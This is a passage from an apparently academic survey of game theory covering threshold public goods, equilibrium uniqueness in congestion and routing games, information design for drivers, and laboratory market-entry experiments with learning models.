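The left side is the benefit of making the work slightly more likely, and the right side is the chance that the player has to pay the extra amount. If the cost c is known, the density of S at c − x replaces E[h(x + S)], so a player has to guess how likely the others are to pledge exactly the missing amount.

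If the cost is uniform between 0 and some maximum C, that difficulty disappears. The density h is 1/C at every total, so E[h(x + S)] is 1/C whatever the others pledge. The right side becomes (x + E[S])/C, which depends only on their average total. (C must be at least the sum of the players' highest values.) The best pledge is then

x = (v − E[S])/2, or zero if that is negative.

With two players and values uniform between 0 and 1, let K be the average pledge. Each player pledges nothing if their value is below K, and half the excess over K otherwise. The average pledge therefore satisfies K = (1 − K)²/4, so K = 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. If the cost is uniform between 0 and 2, the work goes ahead about 17% of the time, although it is worth its cost half the time.

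The equilibrium is unique for any number of players, even if their values come from different distributions. If the group's average total pledge is T, player i's average pledge Kᵢ must equal the average of (vᵢ − T + Kᵢ)/2, counting negative amounts as zero. Raising Kᵢ by a dollar raises the right side by at most 50 cents, so each T has only one matching Kᵢ, which falls or stays level as T rises. The sum of the Kᵢ therefore equals T at only one value of T. This also rules out asymmetric equilibria among identical players.

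| Players | Lowest value at which anyone pledges | Average pledge | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.172 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.058 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.008 | 0.83 |

When a new player joins, the existing players each pledge less, but the total still rises. It doesn't rise nearly enough to pay for projects whose cost grows with the group. If costs range from 0 to the number of players, a group of 100 funds the project less than 1% of the time, although the project is worthwhile half the time.

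Uncertainty about values raises the average pledge in this game. With two players and an average value of 0.5, the average pledge is 0.167 if both values are known to be 0.5, 0.172 if they are uniform, and 0.2 if each is either 0 or 1. Pledges can't go below zero, so spreading the values out raises the pledges of high-value players more than it lowers those of low-value players.

Allowing pledges of any size doesn't necessarily raise more money than asking for a fixed sum. In the two-player example, the average pledge is exactly the same whether the organiser allows any amount or accepts only pledges of about 0.41. Any other fixed amount raises less.

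Uniqueness depends on very low costs being possible. If values never exceed 1 and the cost is always at least 1, it is still an equilibrium for nobody to pledge, no matter how uncertain the cost is.

Each extra dollar can also have an effect when the size of the public good is variable. In *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information*, Martimort and Moreira (2010) let two contributors offer payments that depend on how much of the good a producer supplies. When values are uniformly distributed, they prove that the equilibrium is unique among those in which the offers reveal the contributors' private information. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2016) show that games with an uncertain threshold match the standard model of a variable public good when a player's best contribution is a linear function of what the others give.

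### When uncertainty raises contributions

*Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride 2004, published in 2006) returns to fixed-size contributions without refunds and makes the required number of contributors uncertain. Everyone places the same known value on the good. As before, a contribution is worth making if its pivot probability is at least its cost divided by that value. Widening the range of possible thresholds lowers the pivot probability near the middle of the range and raises it near the ends.

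In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, McBride (2010) illustrates the result with five players and three ranges of thresholds. Every threshold within a range is equally likely. The table shows the largest number of contributors in a pure equilibrium when a contribution costs 1.

| Value of the good | Threshold is 3 | Threshold from 2 to 4 | Threshold from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
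| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

When the threshold is between 2 and 4, for instance, a fourth contributor is decisive a third of the time. This makes contributing worthwhile if the good is worth 4 but not if it is worth 2. More uncertainty therefore reduces contributions to a low-value good and raises them for a high-value one. At a value of 4, some uncertainty raises contributions, but more ends them.

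In the first two threshold columns, nobody contributing is always an equilibrium as well. In the last column, it is an equilibrium only at the two lower values. In that column, a contribution is decisive one time in five whatever the others do, so each player has a strictly best action that doesn't depend on theirs, and the equilibrium is unique.

McBride tested the prediction on groups of five students and found only limited support for it. Contributions often moved in the predicted direction, but not in every treatment. He also asked the students how many others they expected to contribute. They didn't consistently maximise their expected payoffs given those beliefs, but they were more likely to contribute when their answers implied a higher chance that their contribution would be decisive.

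## Congestion with many players and private messages

In the six-player entry game, expected entry lies between c − 1 and c in all 213 equilibria. That one-player range is large for six players but tiny for a million, so total entry in a very large population is practically the same in every equilibrium, although who enters can differ. The same holds when people choose among many roads, beaches or charging stations, as long as each one gets worse as more people use it.

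Economists usually model a large population of players as a continuum, in which each player is too small to affect anyone else and random differences between players average out. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti et al., 2020) gives the example of n drivers choosing between two identical roads. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver chooses either road with probability 1/2, so the number of drivers on each road has a binomial distribution. The standard deviation of that number is 5% of the traffic with 100 drivers and 0.5% with 10,000.

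### Why total use is the same in every equilibrium

Suppose two equilibria differ in how many people choose each option. The options with more users in the second equilibrium are worse there than in the first, and the others are at least as good. Anyone who chose one of the others in the first equilibrium therefore won't switch to an option that gained users. But those options can't gain users in total unless someone switches to them, so each option must have the same number of users in both equilibria.

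*Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* (Milchtaich, 2000) proves this for players who may differ both in their tastes and in how much crowding bothers them. Each player's payoff is also the same in every equilibrium.

The argument fails in small groups because a player who switches adds to the crowd he joins. If there are as many players as options and crowding is severe enough, any assignment of one player to each option is an equilibrium. Two players may both want to swap places, but neither would gain by moving alone. In a continuum, one player's move does not affect crowding, so each would move.

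Finite games of this kind always have a pure equilibrium, as Milchtaich (1996) showed in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*. When players differ in how crowding affects them, the game generally has no potential function that rises with every profitable switch. With at least three players and three options, players who take turns switching to their best replies can cycle without reaching an equilibrium. If the order of moves is random, they almost surely reach one eventually.

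### Who uses each option

Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals the share of drivers using it. If 60% of the drivers come from the north of a town, 40% come from the south, and all have the same tastes, each road carries half the traffic in equilibrium. Any mixture of northerners and southerners that keeps this even split is an equilibrium.

Now suppose northerners would accept a trip that is 0.1 longer to use road A. Road A then carries 55% of the traffic, all of it from the north. Road B carries all the southerners and the remaining northerners, who make up 5% of the traffic. This is the only equilibrium, because northerners are indifferent only when A is slower by 0.1, and southerners then all prefer B.

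Milchtaich's 2000 paper shows that the second case is typical. In a precise topological sense, almost every large crowding game has exactly one equilibrium. If the population consists of finitely many groups, any two groups typically have at most one best option in common. Milchtaich applies this to animals choosing where to feed. The number of species that find more than one habitat equally good is typically smaller than the number of habitats.

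When people have private values for several options, describing their choices takes more than a single cutoff, but *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) shows that one threshold per destination is enough. Suppose a trip to the park costs t₁ and a trip to the beach costs t₂. Someone who values them at v₁ and v₂ goes to the park if v₁ − t₁ is positive and larger than v₂ − t₂. The two travel costs are thus the thresholds that divide the possible pairs of values according to whether a person goes to the park, goes to the beach or stays at home.

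### When crowding at one option affects another

Cars and buses often share a road, so more bus traffic also delays drivers. Bhattacharya and Makiranta (2026), in *Discrete Choice under Congestion*, extend the uniqueness result to such cases under a condition they call relative congestion dominance. The condition requires that when people shift towards a set of options, no option in the set becomes more attractive relative to any option outside it. It can fail if extra buses slow cars more than they slow other buses, because a shift towards buses could then make buses more attractive relative to cars.

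The proof again shows that nobody would move towards the options whose shares rise. Bhattacharya and Makiranta assume that ties between options have probability zero, but they don't require payoffs to fall strictly with crowding, so an uncongested road may stay just as fast as traffic grows. The effect of congestion can be arbitrarily large, whereas contraction arguments work only if it is small.

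They apply the theorem to 25,325 applicants to the University of Cambridge, who each apply through one college and have a lower chance of an offer if that college is popular. Because the equilibrium is unique, a change in policy has one predicted outcome. Higher rents at oversubscribed colleges would leave the median man £98.27 worse off and the median woman £27.59 better off. Assigning applicants to colleges at random would make both men and women worse off, because they would lose their choice of college without improving their chances of admission.

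Total use can differ between equilibria when players benefit from crowding. Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, give an example that works like a street of length one with a café at each end. People live evenly along the street, and each wants a short walk and a busy café. If a café's attraction rises one for one with its share of customers, any point on the street can divide the two cafés' customers. When crowding hurts, Dupont and colleagues prove uniqueness even if some people add more to the crowding than others, as electric cars with large batteries do at a charging station.

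Uniqueness is harder to guarantee on road networks because routes overlap. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, shows that traffic flows may differ between equilibria, even with very many drivers, if drivers have different costs for the same road. Milchtaich also finds that, on networks with one origin and one destination, travel costs are certain to be unique only if the network is one of a few simple types or is made of these joined end to end.

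### Private messages about the roads

Suppose an accident or bad weather may have slowed some roads, and drivers receive different messages about it. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, assume that the share of drivers who get each message depends only on the state of the roads. Each driver takes the route with the lowest expected time, given his message. If a road's travel time rises strictly with traffic and is the same for everyone on it, traffic on each road in each state is the same in every equilibrium.

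To see why, let f and g be the traffic flows in two equilibria, and let τ(f) and τ(g) be the resulting travel times. In the first equilibrium, drivers already take the quickest routes given their messages. At the travel times τ(f), switching them all to their routes in the second equilibrium therefore can't reduce their total expected time. The reverse holds at τ(g). Adding the two inequalities gives

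E[Σ (f − g)(τ(f) − τ(g))] ≤ 0,

where the sum is over roads. But each term is positive if traffic on that road differs, because more traffic means a longer trip. The flows must therefore be equal in every state.

The two-firm entry game can have several symmetric equilibria when the firms' signals usually disagree. That can't happen in the congestion game with many drivers, because the state of the roads determines how many drivers get each message. A driver can therefore learn about the other drivers' messages from his own only by learning about the state of the roads.

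### A coordinated fleet among selfish drivers

A delivery company that directs thousands of vans is not negligible. It takes account of how each van slows the others, while independent drivers consider only their own trips. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, study a network shared by one such fleet and a mass of selfish drivers, where the fleet and the drivers receive different messages. They prove that there is exactly one Bayesian equilibrium if travel times are strictly increasing and convex in traffic and

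2τ′ > fτ″

on every road, in every state and at every feasible level of traffic. Here f is the fleet's traffic on the road, and τ′ and τ″ are the first and second derivatives of its travel time with respect to total traffic.

The condition excludes roads where delays grow too abruptly. It always holds if travel time is linear in traffic, since τ″ is then zero. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the condition holds only when the fleet makes up less than two thirds of the vehicles on the road. The fleet could have a road to itself, so the theorem doesn't cover the fourth-power case, but the equilibrium may still be unique.

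In an example from the paper, equal amounts of fleet and selfish traffic share two roads with travel times 4f₁ + W and 8f₂, where f₁ and f₂ now stand for total traffic on each road. W is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The fleet learns nothing about W, while each selfish driver gets one of two weakly informative messages. In equilibrium, the fleet sends two thirds of its vehicles along road 1. Among selfish drivers, 5/12 of those with the first message and 11/12 of those with the second take road 1.

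Solving the indifference conditions finds only equilibria in which some drivers with each message take each road. The theorem rules out any others, such as one in which all drivers with the second message take road 1. A planner who sends these messages can therefore predict the traffic. The two roads have equal travel times in both states, 5.33 when W is 0 and 6 when W is 1, although no selfish driver knows W.

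### Why public information may not help

Road A takes x + θ, where x is the share of drivers using it and the state θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Road B always takes 1. A planner knows θ and wants to shorten the average trip.

If drivers know nothing about θ, they expect A to take x + 0.5, so half of them use it and the average time is 1. If everyone learns θ, they all take A when θ is 0 and B when θ is 1, and the trip takes 1 in both cases. A less precise public announcement doesn't help either. If it leads everyone to believe that θ is 1 with probability q, a share 1 − q takes A, and A's expected time is again 1.

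Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como prove more generally that if travel times are linear and drivers use every route both with no information and with full information, the average travel time is the same in both cases. On parallel roads, this holds because all the roads take the same time in equilibrium, and that time is a linear function of the delays. Its average over all possible delays therefore equals its value at the average delay.

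Information can help if only some drivers get it. Suppose a share λ of drivers learns θ and the rest learn nothing. The informed drivers take A when θ is 0 and B when θ is 1, and half of the uninformed take A. An informed driver's trip takes 0.75 + λ/4 on average, while an uninformed driver's takes 1. If half the drivers are informed, the average over everyone is 0.94. The advantage of knowing θ shrinks as more drivers learn it and disappears when everyone does.

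### Recommendations that drivers will follow

The planner can do better by sending each driver a private recommendation. Suppose she recommends A to a randomly chosen share a of drivers when θ is 0 and to a share b when θ is 1. Drivers know a and b but see only their own recommendation.

If everyone obeys, A takes a when θ is 0 and b + 1 when θ is 1. A driver told to take A thinks that θ is 0 with probability a/(a + b). He obeys if A's expected time is at most 1:

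[a·a + b(b + 1)]/(a + b) ≤ 1, or a² + b² ≤ a.

A driver told to take B thinks that θ is 0 with probability (1 − a)/(2 − a − b). He obeys if A's expected time is at least 1:

[(1 − a)a + (1 − b)(1 + b)]/(2 − a − b) ≥ 1, or b(1 − b) ≥ (1 − a)².

The average time is 1 − [a(1 − a) − b²]/2. Without the obedience conditions, it would be lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 0. But the travel time on A would then be 0.5 or 1, never longer than on B, so drivers told to take B would ignore the recommendation.

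For drivers to obey, the planner has to send more of them to A in both states, until the second condition holds with equality. The average time is then 1 + [b − √(b(1 − b))]/2, which reaches its minimum of 0.896 at b = 0.146 and a = 0.646. If the shares are rounded to 65% and 15%, both conditions hold with a little to spare. A driver told to take A expects a trip of 0.74, and a driver told to take B expects that A would take 1.004.

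| What drivers learn | Share on A when θ = 0 | Share on A when θ = 1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Everyone learns θ | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Half of them learn θ | 75% | 25% | 0.94 |
| Private recommendations | 65% | 15% | 0.90 |
| Planner assigns the roads | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

Private recommendations work because they keep drivers partly uninformed. A driver told to take B can't tell whether A is slow or the planner is keeping A from getting crowded. The recommendations are also fair, since every driver has the same chance of being told to take A.

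More elaborate messages wouldn't improve on this. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como show that a planner can reproduce the traffic from any message rule by recommending routes that drivers are willing to take. For example, telling half the drivers the value of θ has the same effect as recommending A to 75% of drivers when θ is 0 and to 25% when θ is 1. Because equilibrium traffic is unique, drivers won't settle on a different equilibrium after getting the recommendations.

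### When recommendations achieve the best possible traffic

In some networks, drivers will follow recommendations that minimise the average travel time. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como give an exact condition for when this happens, for linear travel times on a class of networks that includes parallel roads, provided that the traffic pattern with the lowest average time uses every route in every state. In one of their examples, road 1 takes 2 plus its share of traffic, and road 2 takes 1.8 plus its share, plus or minus x with equal chance. The average time is 2.4 whether drivers know nothing or everything about the state of road 2. The lowest possible average is 2.395 − x²/8.

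The condition holds in this example if x is at least 0.6, so the planner can achieve the best possible traffic pattern only when road conditions are uncertain enough. In that pattern, road 1 is slower than road 2 by 0.1 on average. Drivers will take road 1 only if the planner recommends it mostly when road 2 is badly delayed, and if that delay is long enough to make up for the difference. With x = 0.8, the recommendations reduce the average travel time from 2.4 to 2.315.

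These results assume that drivers and planner agree on how likely each state is. Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, ask what happens if they don't. In the example with roads A and B, suppose a driver believes before getting his recommendation that θ is 1 with probability μ. He follows a recommendation to take B if

μb(1 − b) ≥ (1 − μ)(1 − a)².

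With shares of 65% and 15%, this requires μ to be at least 0.49, so a driver who is slightly more optimistic about A than the planner will disobey. If the planner instead recommends A to 71% and 16% of drivers, everyone with a μ between 0.4 and 0.6 obeys, and the average time rises only to 0.91. But if drivers may hold any belief, the only recommendations that everyone follows are those that reveal θ, and the average time is 1 again.

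Hu and Ferguson show more generally that recommending the equilibrium traffic for each state is safe whatever drivers believe. When the planner has to allow for a wider range of beliefs, the lowest average time she can achieve stays the same or rises.

### When learning about a road makes drivers worse off

Drivers may also not know that a road exists until a navigation app shows it to them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) show in *Informational Braess' Paradox* that such information can make the drivers who receive it worse off, even though they can ignore it.

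In one of their examples, drivers can take road 5 the whole way, or take road 1 or 2 for the first half of the trip and road 3 or 4 for the second half. A group of 3,250 drivers knows roads 2, 3 and 5. Another 1,000 drivers know roads 1, 4 and 5. The first group then learns about road 1. In the table, x is the number of drivers on a road, in thousands.

| Road | Travel time | Drivers before | Drivers after |
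|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first half) | x/2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 (first half) | x + 0.75 | 750 | 0 |
| 3 (second half) | 4x/3 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 4 (second half) | 2 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 (whole way) | x | 2,500 | 2,750 |

Every trip takes 2.5 before the first group learns about road 1 and 2.75 afterwards. The first group's drivers switch from road 2 to road 1, which slows road 1 for the second group. The second group moves to road 5, slowing that road too. More of the first group's drivers then leave road 5 for roads 1 and 3, until the two routes take equally long. No single driver can avoid the loss by ignoring road 1, because the old routes now take 2.75 as well.

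The classic Braess paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down, is the special case of the informational paradox where all drivers initially lack the same road. As the example shows, the informational paradox can occur on series-parallel networks, where no two routes use the same road in opposite directions, although the classic one can't. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the informational paradox can be ruled out for all travel-time functions only on a smaller class of networks. These networks consist of one or more sections joined end to end, and every route through a section has at least one road that no other route through it uses.

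Parallel roads belong to this class, so drivers who learn about another parallel road are never worse off, although other drivers may be. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few real road networks belong to the class. The paradox can occur on fewer networks if only one group doesn't know some of the routes and then learns about all of them. Learning the routes can then make that group worse off only on networks that aren't series-parallel.

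## Entry experiments: total entry close to capacity

In laboratory experiments, the number of players who enter a market is close to its capacity, although the players can't agree on who should enter. Daniel Kahneman saw this in pilot experiments and wrote in 1988 that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic".

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, quote this remark but add that the match between entry and capacity is imperfect, with too many people entering when capacity is low and too few when it is high. They explain both the match and the errors by assuming that people reason only a step or two ahead. In their game, entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and nothing otherwise, while those who stay out earn 0.5.

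Some people in the model choose at random, so half of them enter. People who think one step ahead expect everyone else to choose at random and enter only if there is room for more than half the players. People who think two steps ahead expect a mixture of these two types and enter only if that mixture would leave room. If people think 1.5 steps ahead on average, the model predicts the following for a very large group.

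| Share of players the market has room for | Share who enter |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 90% | 89% |

People who think further ahead correct most of the others' errors, although everyone moves at the same time. In Camerer and colleagues' own entry data, the best-fitting average was only about 0.7 steps of thinking. At that average, nearly half the players choose at random, and the errors at extreme capacities are larger than in the table.

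### Groups of twenty

Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, studied the linear entry game with 20 players. Staying out paid 1, and each of m entrants earned 1 + 2(c − m), where c was the capacity. In one experiment, three groups played 100 rounds each, and c took each odd value from 1 to 19 once in every block of ten rounds.

When c is 11, for example, entry by either 10 or 11 players is an equilibrium, because the eleventh player earns 1 whether he enters or not. On average, the groups missed the nearest equilibrium by 2.1 players in the first ten rounds, by 0.8 in the next ten, and by less than one for the rest of the experiment.

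The groups didn't learn to restrict entry, although they would have earned much more by doing so. With a capacity of 17, the 20 players together earn 20 if 17 enter, 52 if 16 enter and 164 if 8 or 9 enter.

In a later experiment, Rapoport, Seale and colleagues (1998, *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*) compared games where staying out earned money with games where it cost money. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so entry might have exceeded the equilibrium level when staying out cost money. Total entry was extremely close to the Nash equilibrium prediction in both kinds of game.

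Rapoport, Seale and Winter (2000), in *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, found that total entry was also close to equilibrium when players could choose between two markets. This is a harder problem because players have to divide themselves among three options. For instance, with 20 players, linear payoffs and capacities of 8 and 4, each player in the symmetric equilibrium enters the larger market with probability 7/19, the smaller one with probability 3/19, and otherwise stays out.

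The same three economists then gave players different entry costs in *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players* (2002). Total entry again fitted the equilibrium prediction. The theory was less accurate about differences between players with different costs, and it did not explain differences among players with the same cost. Seale and Olson likewise found that neither differences between players nor uncertainty about capacity harmed coordination much.

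### Announcing an intention to enter

In *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, Sundali and Seale (2004) let players announce their plans because real firms often do. In each of 50 rounds, players could announce that they would enter, announce that they would stay out, or give no indication. They then saw how many players had made each choice. Players in two groups of 20 could break their word for free, while those in two other groups paid 12.5 cents each time.

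| | Breaking one's word is free | Breaking one's word costs 12.5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of announcements that were "enter" | 69% | 36% |
| Share of those players who then entered | 60% | 98% |
| Average number of entrants | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The average capacity was 10, so total entry was close to capacity in both conditions. It was no closer to equilibrium than in the groups of Sundali and colleagues, where players could not make announcements. When announcements were free, many players apparently tried to discourage the others by saying they would enter.

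Sundali and Seale also paid players for accurate forecasts of total entry. The best forecast was the capacity, but some players were far off. With free announcements, one player forecast 15 entrants when the market had room for one. Players acted on their forecasts, entering 75% of the time when they expected too few entrants and 28% when they expected too many. Total entry was near equilibrium even though many players forecast it wrongly.

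### Very different individuals

If everyone played the symmetric mixed equilibrium with a capacity of 11, each player would enter with probability 10/19. Over ten rounds at that capacity, 89% of players would enter between three and seven times. *Price-Setting and Attainment of Equilibrium* (Collins, James and colleagues, 2017) quotes Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport's summary of the early experiments, which reports that at every capacity the number of entries varied more between players than the symmetric equilibrium predicts.

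Individual behaviour didn't fit a pure equilibrium either, because the same player often entered in one round and stayed out in another with the same capacity. In the games with gains and losses, Rapoport, Seale and colleagues found large individual differences that did not diminish over time.

Players can follow very different rules and together produce the right total. Suppose each of 20 players has a cutoff, so that the first enters when the capacity is at least 1, the second when it is at least 2, and so on up to 20. At every capacity c, exactly c players enter. The first player always enters and the last almost never does, but the group is always at a pure equilibrium.

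With experience, most players in the two-market experiment came to behave somewhat like this, entering when the combined capacity of the two markets exceeded a personal cutoff. They chose between the markets at random, with probabilities that depended on the two capacities. These cutoffs differ from those in the games with private costs because everyone here had the same payoffs and saw the same capacities, so the players differed only in the rules they adopted.

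### Why total entry is weak evidence

Expected entry lies between c − 1 and c in every equilibrium of the linear game, so we can't tell from an average close to capacity which equilibrium a group is playing. The group may not be in equilibrium at all, since players who enter too often can offset others who enter too rarely.

The variation from round to round is more informative. In a pure equilibrium, the number of entrants would always be an equilibrium number. If all 20 players instead randomised independently with the symmetric equilibrium probabilities, they would miss the nearest equilibrium number by an average of 0.92 players over the ten capacities. The groups in Sundali and colleagues' experiment missed by about the same amount after the first ten rounds, so their totals were much less accurate than those of a group that has settled who enters.

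Researchers also often report the correlation between capacity and entry. Erev and Rapoport report about 0.90 for single groups of 20 and about 0.98 when they combined several groups. If everyone played the symmetric mixed equilibrium in the experiment with odd capacities, the correlation would be about 0.96 for a single group. But Collins and colleagues conclude that even a very high correlation isn't enough to show that a group has reached equilibrium. It shows only that entry rises steadily with capacity, and it would be almost perfect even if the number of entrants were always about half the capacity, which is far from equilibrium.

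### A market with a fixed number of places

In Zwick and Rapoport's experiment, players in groups of six paid a fee to compete for a fixed number of places. Total entry did not converge to equilibrium, and the groups did not learn to raise their total earnings by entering less often. Zwick and Rapoport attribute this to features of the payoffs that made players compete strongly to get in.

In the linear game, profits shrink as the market fills up, so the player who takes the last place gains little ($0.20 in the six-player example with a capacity of 2.1). In a market with a fixed number of places and a fixed prize, the last place is worth as much as the first, so players have a strong reason to enter until the market is full. One extra entrant can then eliminate everybody's profit.

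This kind of payoff also makes total entry a harder test of the theory. In the earlier example with six players, two places and a $1 prize, the pure equilibria have two entrants at any fee between zero and $1, but expected entry in the symmetric equilibrium depends heavily on the fee.

| Entry fee | Entrants in a pure equilibrium | Expected entrants in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2 | 3.5 |
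| $0.50 | 2 | 1.9 |
| $0.90 | 2 | 0.7 |

At the lowest fee, entry in the symmetric equilibrium exceeds capacity 80% of the time. In the linear game, a group whose entry is anywhere near capacity will almost always match an equilibrium total. Here, players also have to respond correctly to the fee, and total entry differs greatly across the equilibria.

Zwick and Rapoport's groups were also much smaller than the groups of 20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payoffs. As in the earlier experiments, individuals differed greatly. Some players always made the same choice, whatever the capacity, the fee or the previous results. Others seemed to randomise, either with the equilibrium probabilities or at a constant rate of their own. The most common type of player made choices that depended on earlier rounds in ways that no model of independent randomisation can explain. According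 to Zwick and Rapoport, these players adjusted their choices by a simple principle of strategic reasoning.

### Letting sellers set their own prices

The linear entry game can also describe a market in which a rule sets the price. Collins and colleagues used groups of five. In one version, entering cost 4, and each entrant sold one unit at a price of 2(5 − m), where m was the number of entrants. Everyone also received 1 whether or not they entered. With two entrants, the price was 6 and each made a profit of 2 from entering. With three, the price just covered the cost, and with four, each lost 2. The pure equilibria therefore have two or three entrants.

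In another treatment, Collins and colleagues let the entrants set their own prices after learning how many units were for sale. Computerised buyers then bought the cheapest units first, starting with the buyer who valued a unit most. This game has more equilibria than the original because sellers could also collude on prices. But if sellers expect to charge the highest price at which all the units will sell, their entry decision is the same as in the original game.

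Groups reached the competitive outcome (three entrants in this example) faster when sellers set their own prices. In the ordinary entry game, the number of entrants and the resulting price tended to cycle, so Collins and colleagues doubt that players were deliberately randomising. Like Duffy and Hopkins, they interpret the fluctuations as part of a slow movement towards a pure equilibrium. Groups also came closer to equilibrium when conditions stayed the same from round to round.

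To test whether their description of the game explained the difference, Collins and colleagues ran four versions of the entry game with identical incentives. Some players saw a formula and others a table of prices, and either the capacity or the entry cost varied. For example, a capacity of 3 with no entry cost gives the same incentives as a capacity of 5 with an entry cost of 4.

### Can one rule describe everybody?

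An experiment at the University of Jaume I in Spain tested whether a single behavioural rule could explain the different entry rates within a group. The 240 students played in 24 groups of ten for 150 rounds. In some groups, the payoff from entering dropped abruptly once the market was full. In others, it first rose with the number of entrants and then fell.

Entry depended on both the shape and size of the payoffs. When payoffs were high, entry was below the symmetric equilibrium for every payoff shape. When payoffs were low, entry was above the equilibrium in the groups with the abrupt drop in payoffs. Groups with the same payoffs had similar average entry, but entry varied widely among individuals within each group.

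The experimenters fitted two models to these individual entry rates. In the exploration model, players favour the more profitable action but sometimes try the other one to learn about the market. Each player i enters with probability

pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−λ × expected gain from entering)),

where λ measures how strongly players respond to profit. This is the same equation as in a standard model of noisy decision making. In the impulse balance model, players feel drawn towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round. The model's one parameter, κ, is the weight they give to the impulse to stay out, compared with the impulse to enter.

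Both models allow players to enter at different rates even if they all share the same λ or κ. A player doesn't compete with himself, so someone who rarely enters faces more competition from the rest of the group than someone who always enters, and has less reason to enter when extra entrants lower the payoff. The test checks whether these differences in competition can explain the differences in entry rates. If they can't, it sorts the ten players into two, three or four clusters of players with similar entry rates and gives each cluster its own parameter.

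| Result over all 150 rounds | Exploration model | Impulse balance model |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter is enough | 8 groups | 0 groups |
| Two to four parameters are needed | 12 groups | 14 groups |
| Test rejects even four parameters | 4 groups (17%) | 10 groups (42%) |

With a more efficient estimation method, the rejection rates were 25% for the exploration model and still 42% for impulse balance. With the original method, the rates in the last 75 rounds fell to zero for the exploration model and 25% for impulse balance.

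The experimenters preferred the impulse balance model to the exploration model, although the test rejected it more often, for two reasons. Over all 150 rounds, about half of the exploration model's estimates of λ in the groups where the test didn't reject it were unusable, mostly because they were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If λ is zero, the model predicts only that players toss a fair coin. The exploration model also couldn't explain the clusters of players who rarely entered, whereas impulse balance could. Even in the groups where the test didn't reject impulse balance, that model needed at least two values of κ to fit the players, including in the last 75 rounds.

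## Learning in repeated entry games

In most early entry experiments, the capacity changed from round to round, so the players had no fixed set of places to divide among themselves. When the same people play the same game many times, theories of learning predict sorting, in which some players always enter and the rest always stay out. These theories also predict that total entry stabilizes long before the players have sorted.

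### Two learning rules

In the two learning rules that economists have studied most, a player keeps a running score for each action, called its propensity. The higher an action's propensity, the more likely the player is to choose it.

Under reinforcement learning, a rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev introduced to game theory, the player adds each payoff to the propensity of the action he took. If his propensities are q₁ for entering and q₂ for staying out, he enters with probability q₁/(q₁ + q₂). He doesn't need to know the payoff rule, or even that he is playing against other people. (Payoffs have to be positive, since a negative propensity would make no sense in this formula.)

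Under hypothetical reinforcement, the player also adds to the other propensity what the other action would have paid. He therefore has to know the payoff rule and how many others entered. In round n he enters with probability

exp(βq₁/n) / [exp(βq₁/n) + exp(βq₂/n)],

where q₁/n and q₂/n are roughly the average payoffs of the two actions so far, and β measures how sensitive he is to the difference. This is a form of stochastic fictitious play, in which a player expects others to behave as they have on average in the past and usually, but not always, chooses the better reply.

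### Two rounds by hand

Suppose each player in the six-player game with a capacity of 2.1, where staying out pays $8, starts with a 25% chance of entering. For reinforcement, the starting propensities are 10 for entering and 30 for staying out. For hypothetical reinforcement, they are 6.9 and 8, which count as one earlier round, and β is 1.

In round 1, players A, B and C enter and earn $6.20 each. Under reinforcement, each player's propensity to enter rises to 16.2, so the chance of entering rises to 16.2/46.2, or 35%. They would have earned more by staying out, but they become more likely to enter because any positive payoff strengthens the action that produced it.

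Under hypothetical reinforcement, A, B and C also add the $8 they gave up, and their chance of entering falls to 19%. The chance for D, E and F falls further, to 8%, because any of them would have been a fourth entrant and earned only $4.20.

In round 2, only A enters, and earns $10.20. Each of the others would have been a second entrant and earned $8.20.

| Chance of entering | Reinforcement | Hypothetical reinforcement |
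|---|---|---|
| At the start, everyone | 25% | 25% |
| After round 1: A, B and C | 35% | 19% |
| After round 1: D, E and F | 21% | 8% |
| After round 2: A | 47% | 44% |
| After round 2: B and C | 30% | 29% |
| After round 2: D, E and F | 18% | 17% |

Under both rules, identical players have already begun to diverge. Reinforcement leads players to repeat the actions they have been paid for, while under hypothetical reinforcement they diverge because those who entered faced one fewer opposing entrant than those who stayed out.

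### How entry probabilities move on average

Let y be a player's probability of entering and Q the sum of his two propensities. If he enters and earns u, his probability rises by about (1 − y)u/Q. If he stays out and earns v, it falls by about yv/Q. He enters with probability y, so the expected change is

y(1 − y) · r(c − 1 − S)/Q,

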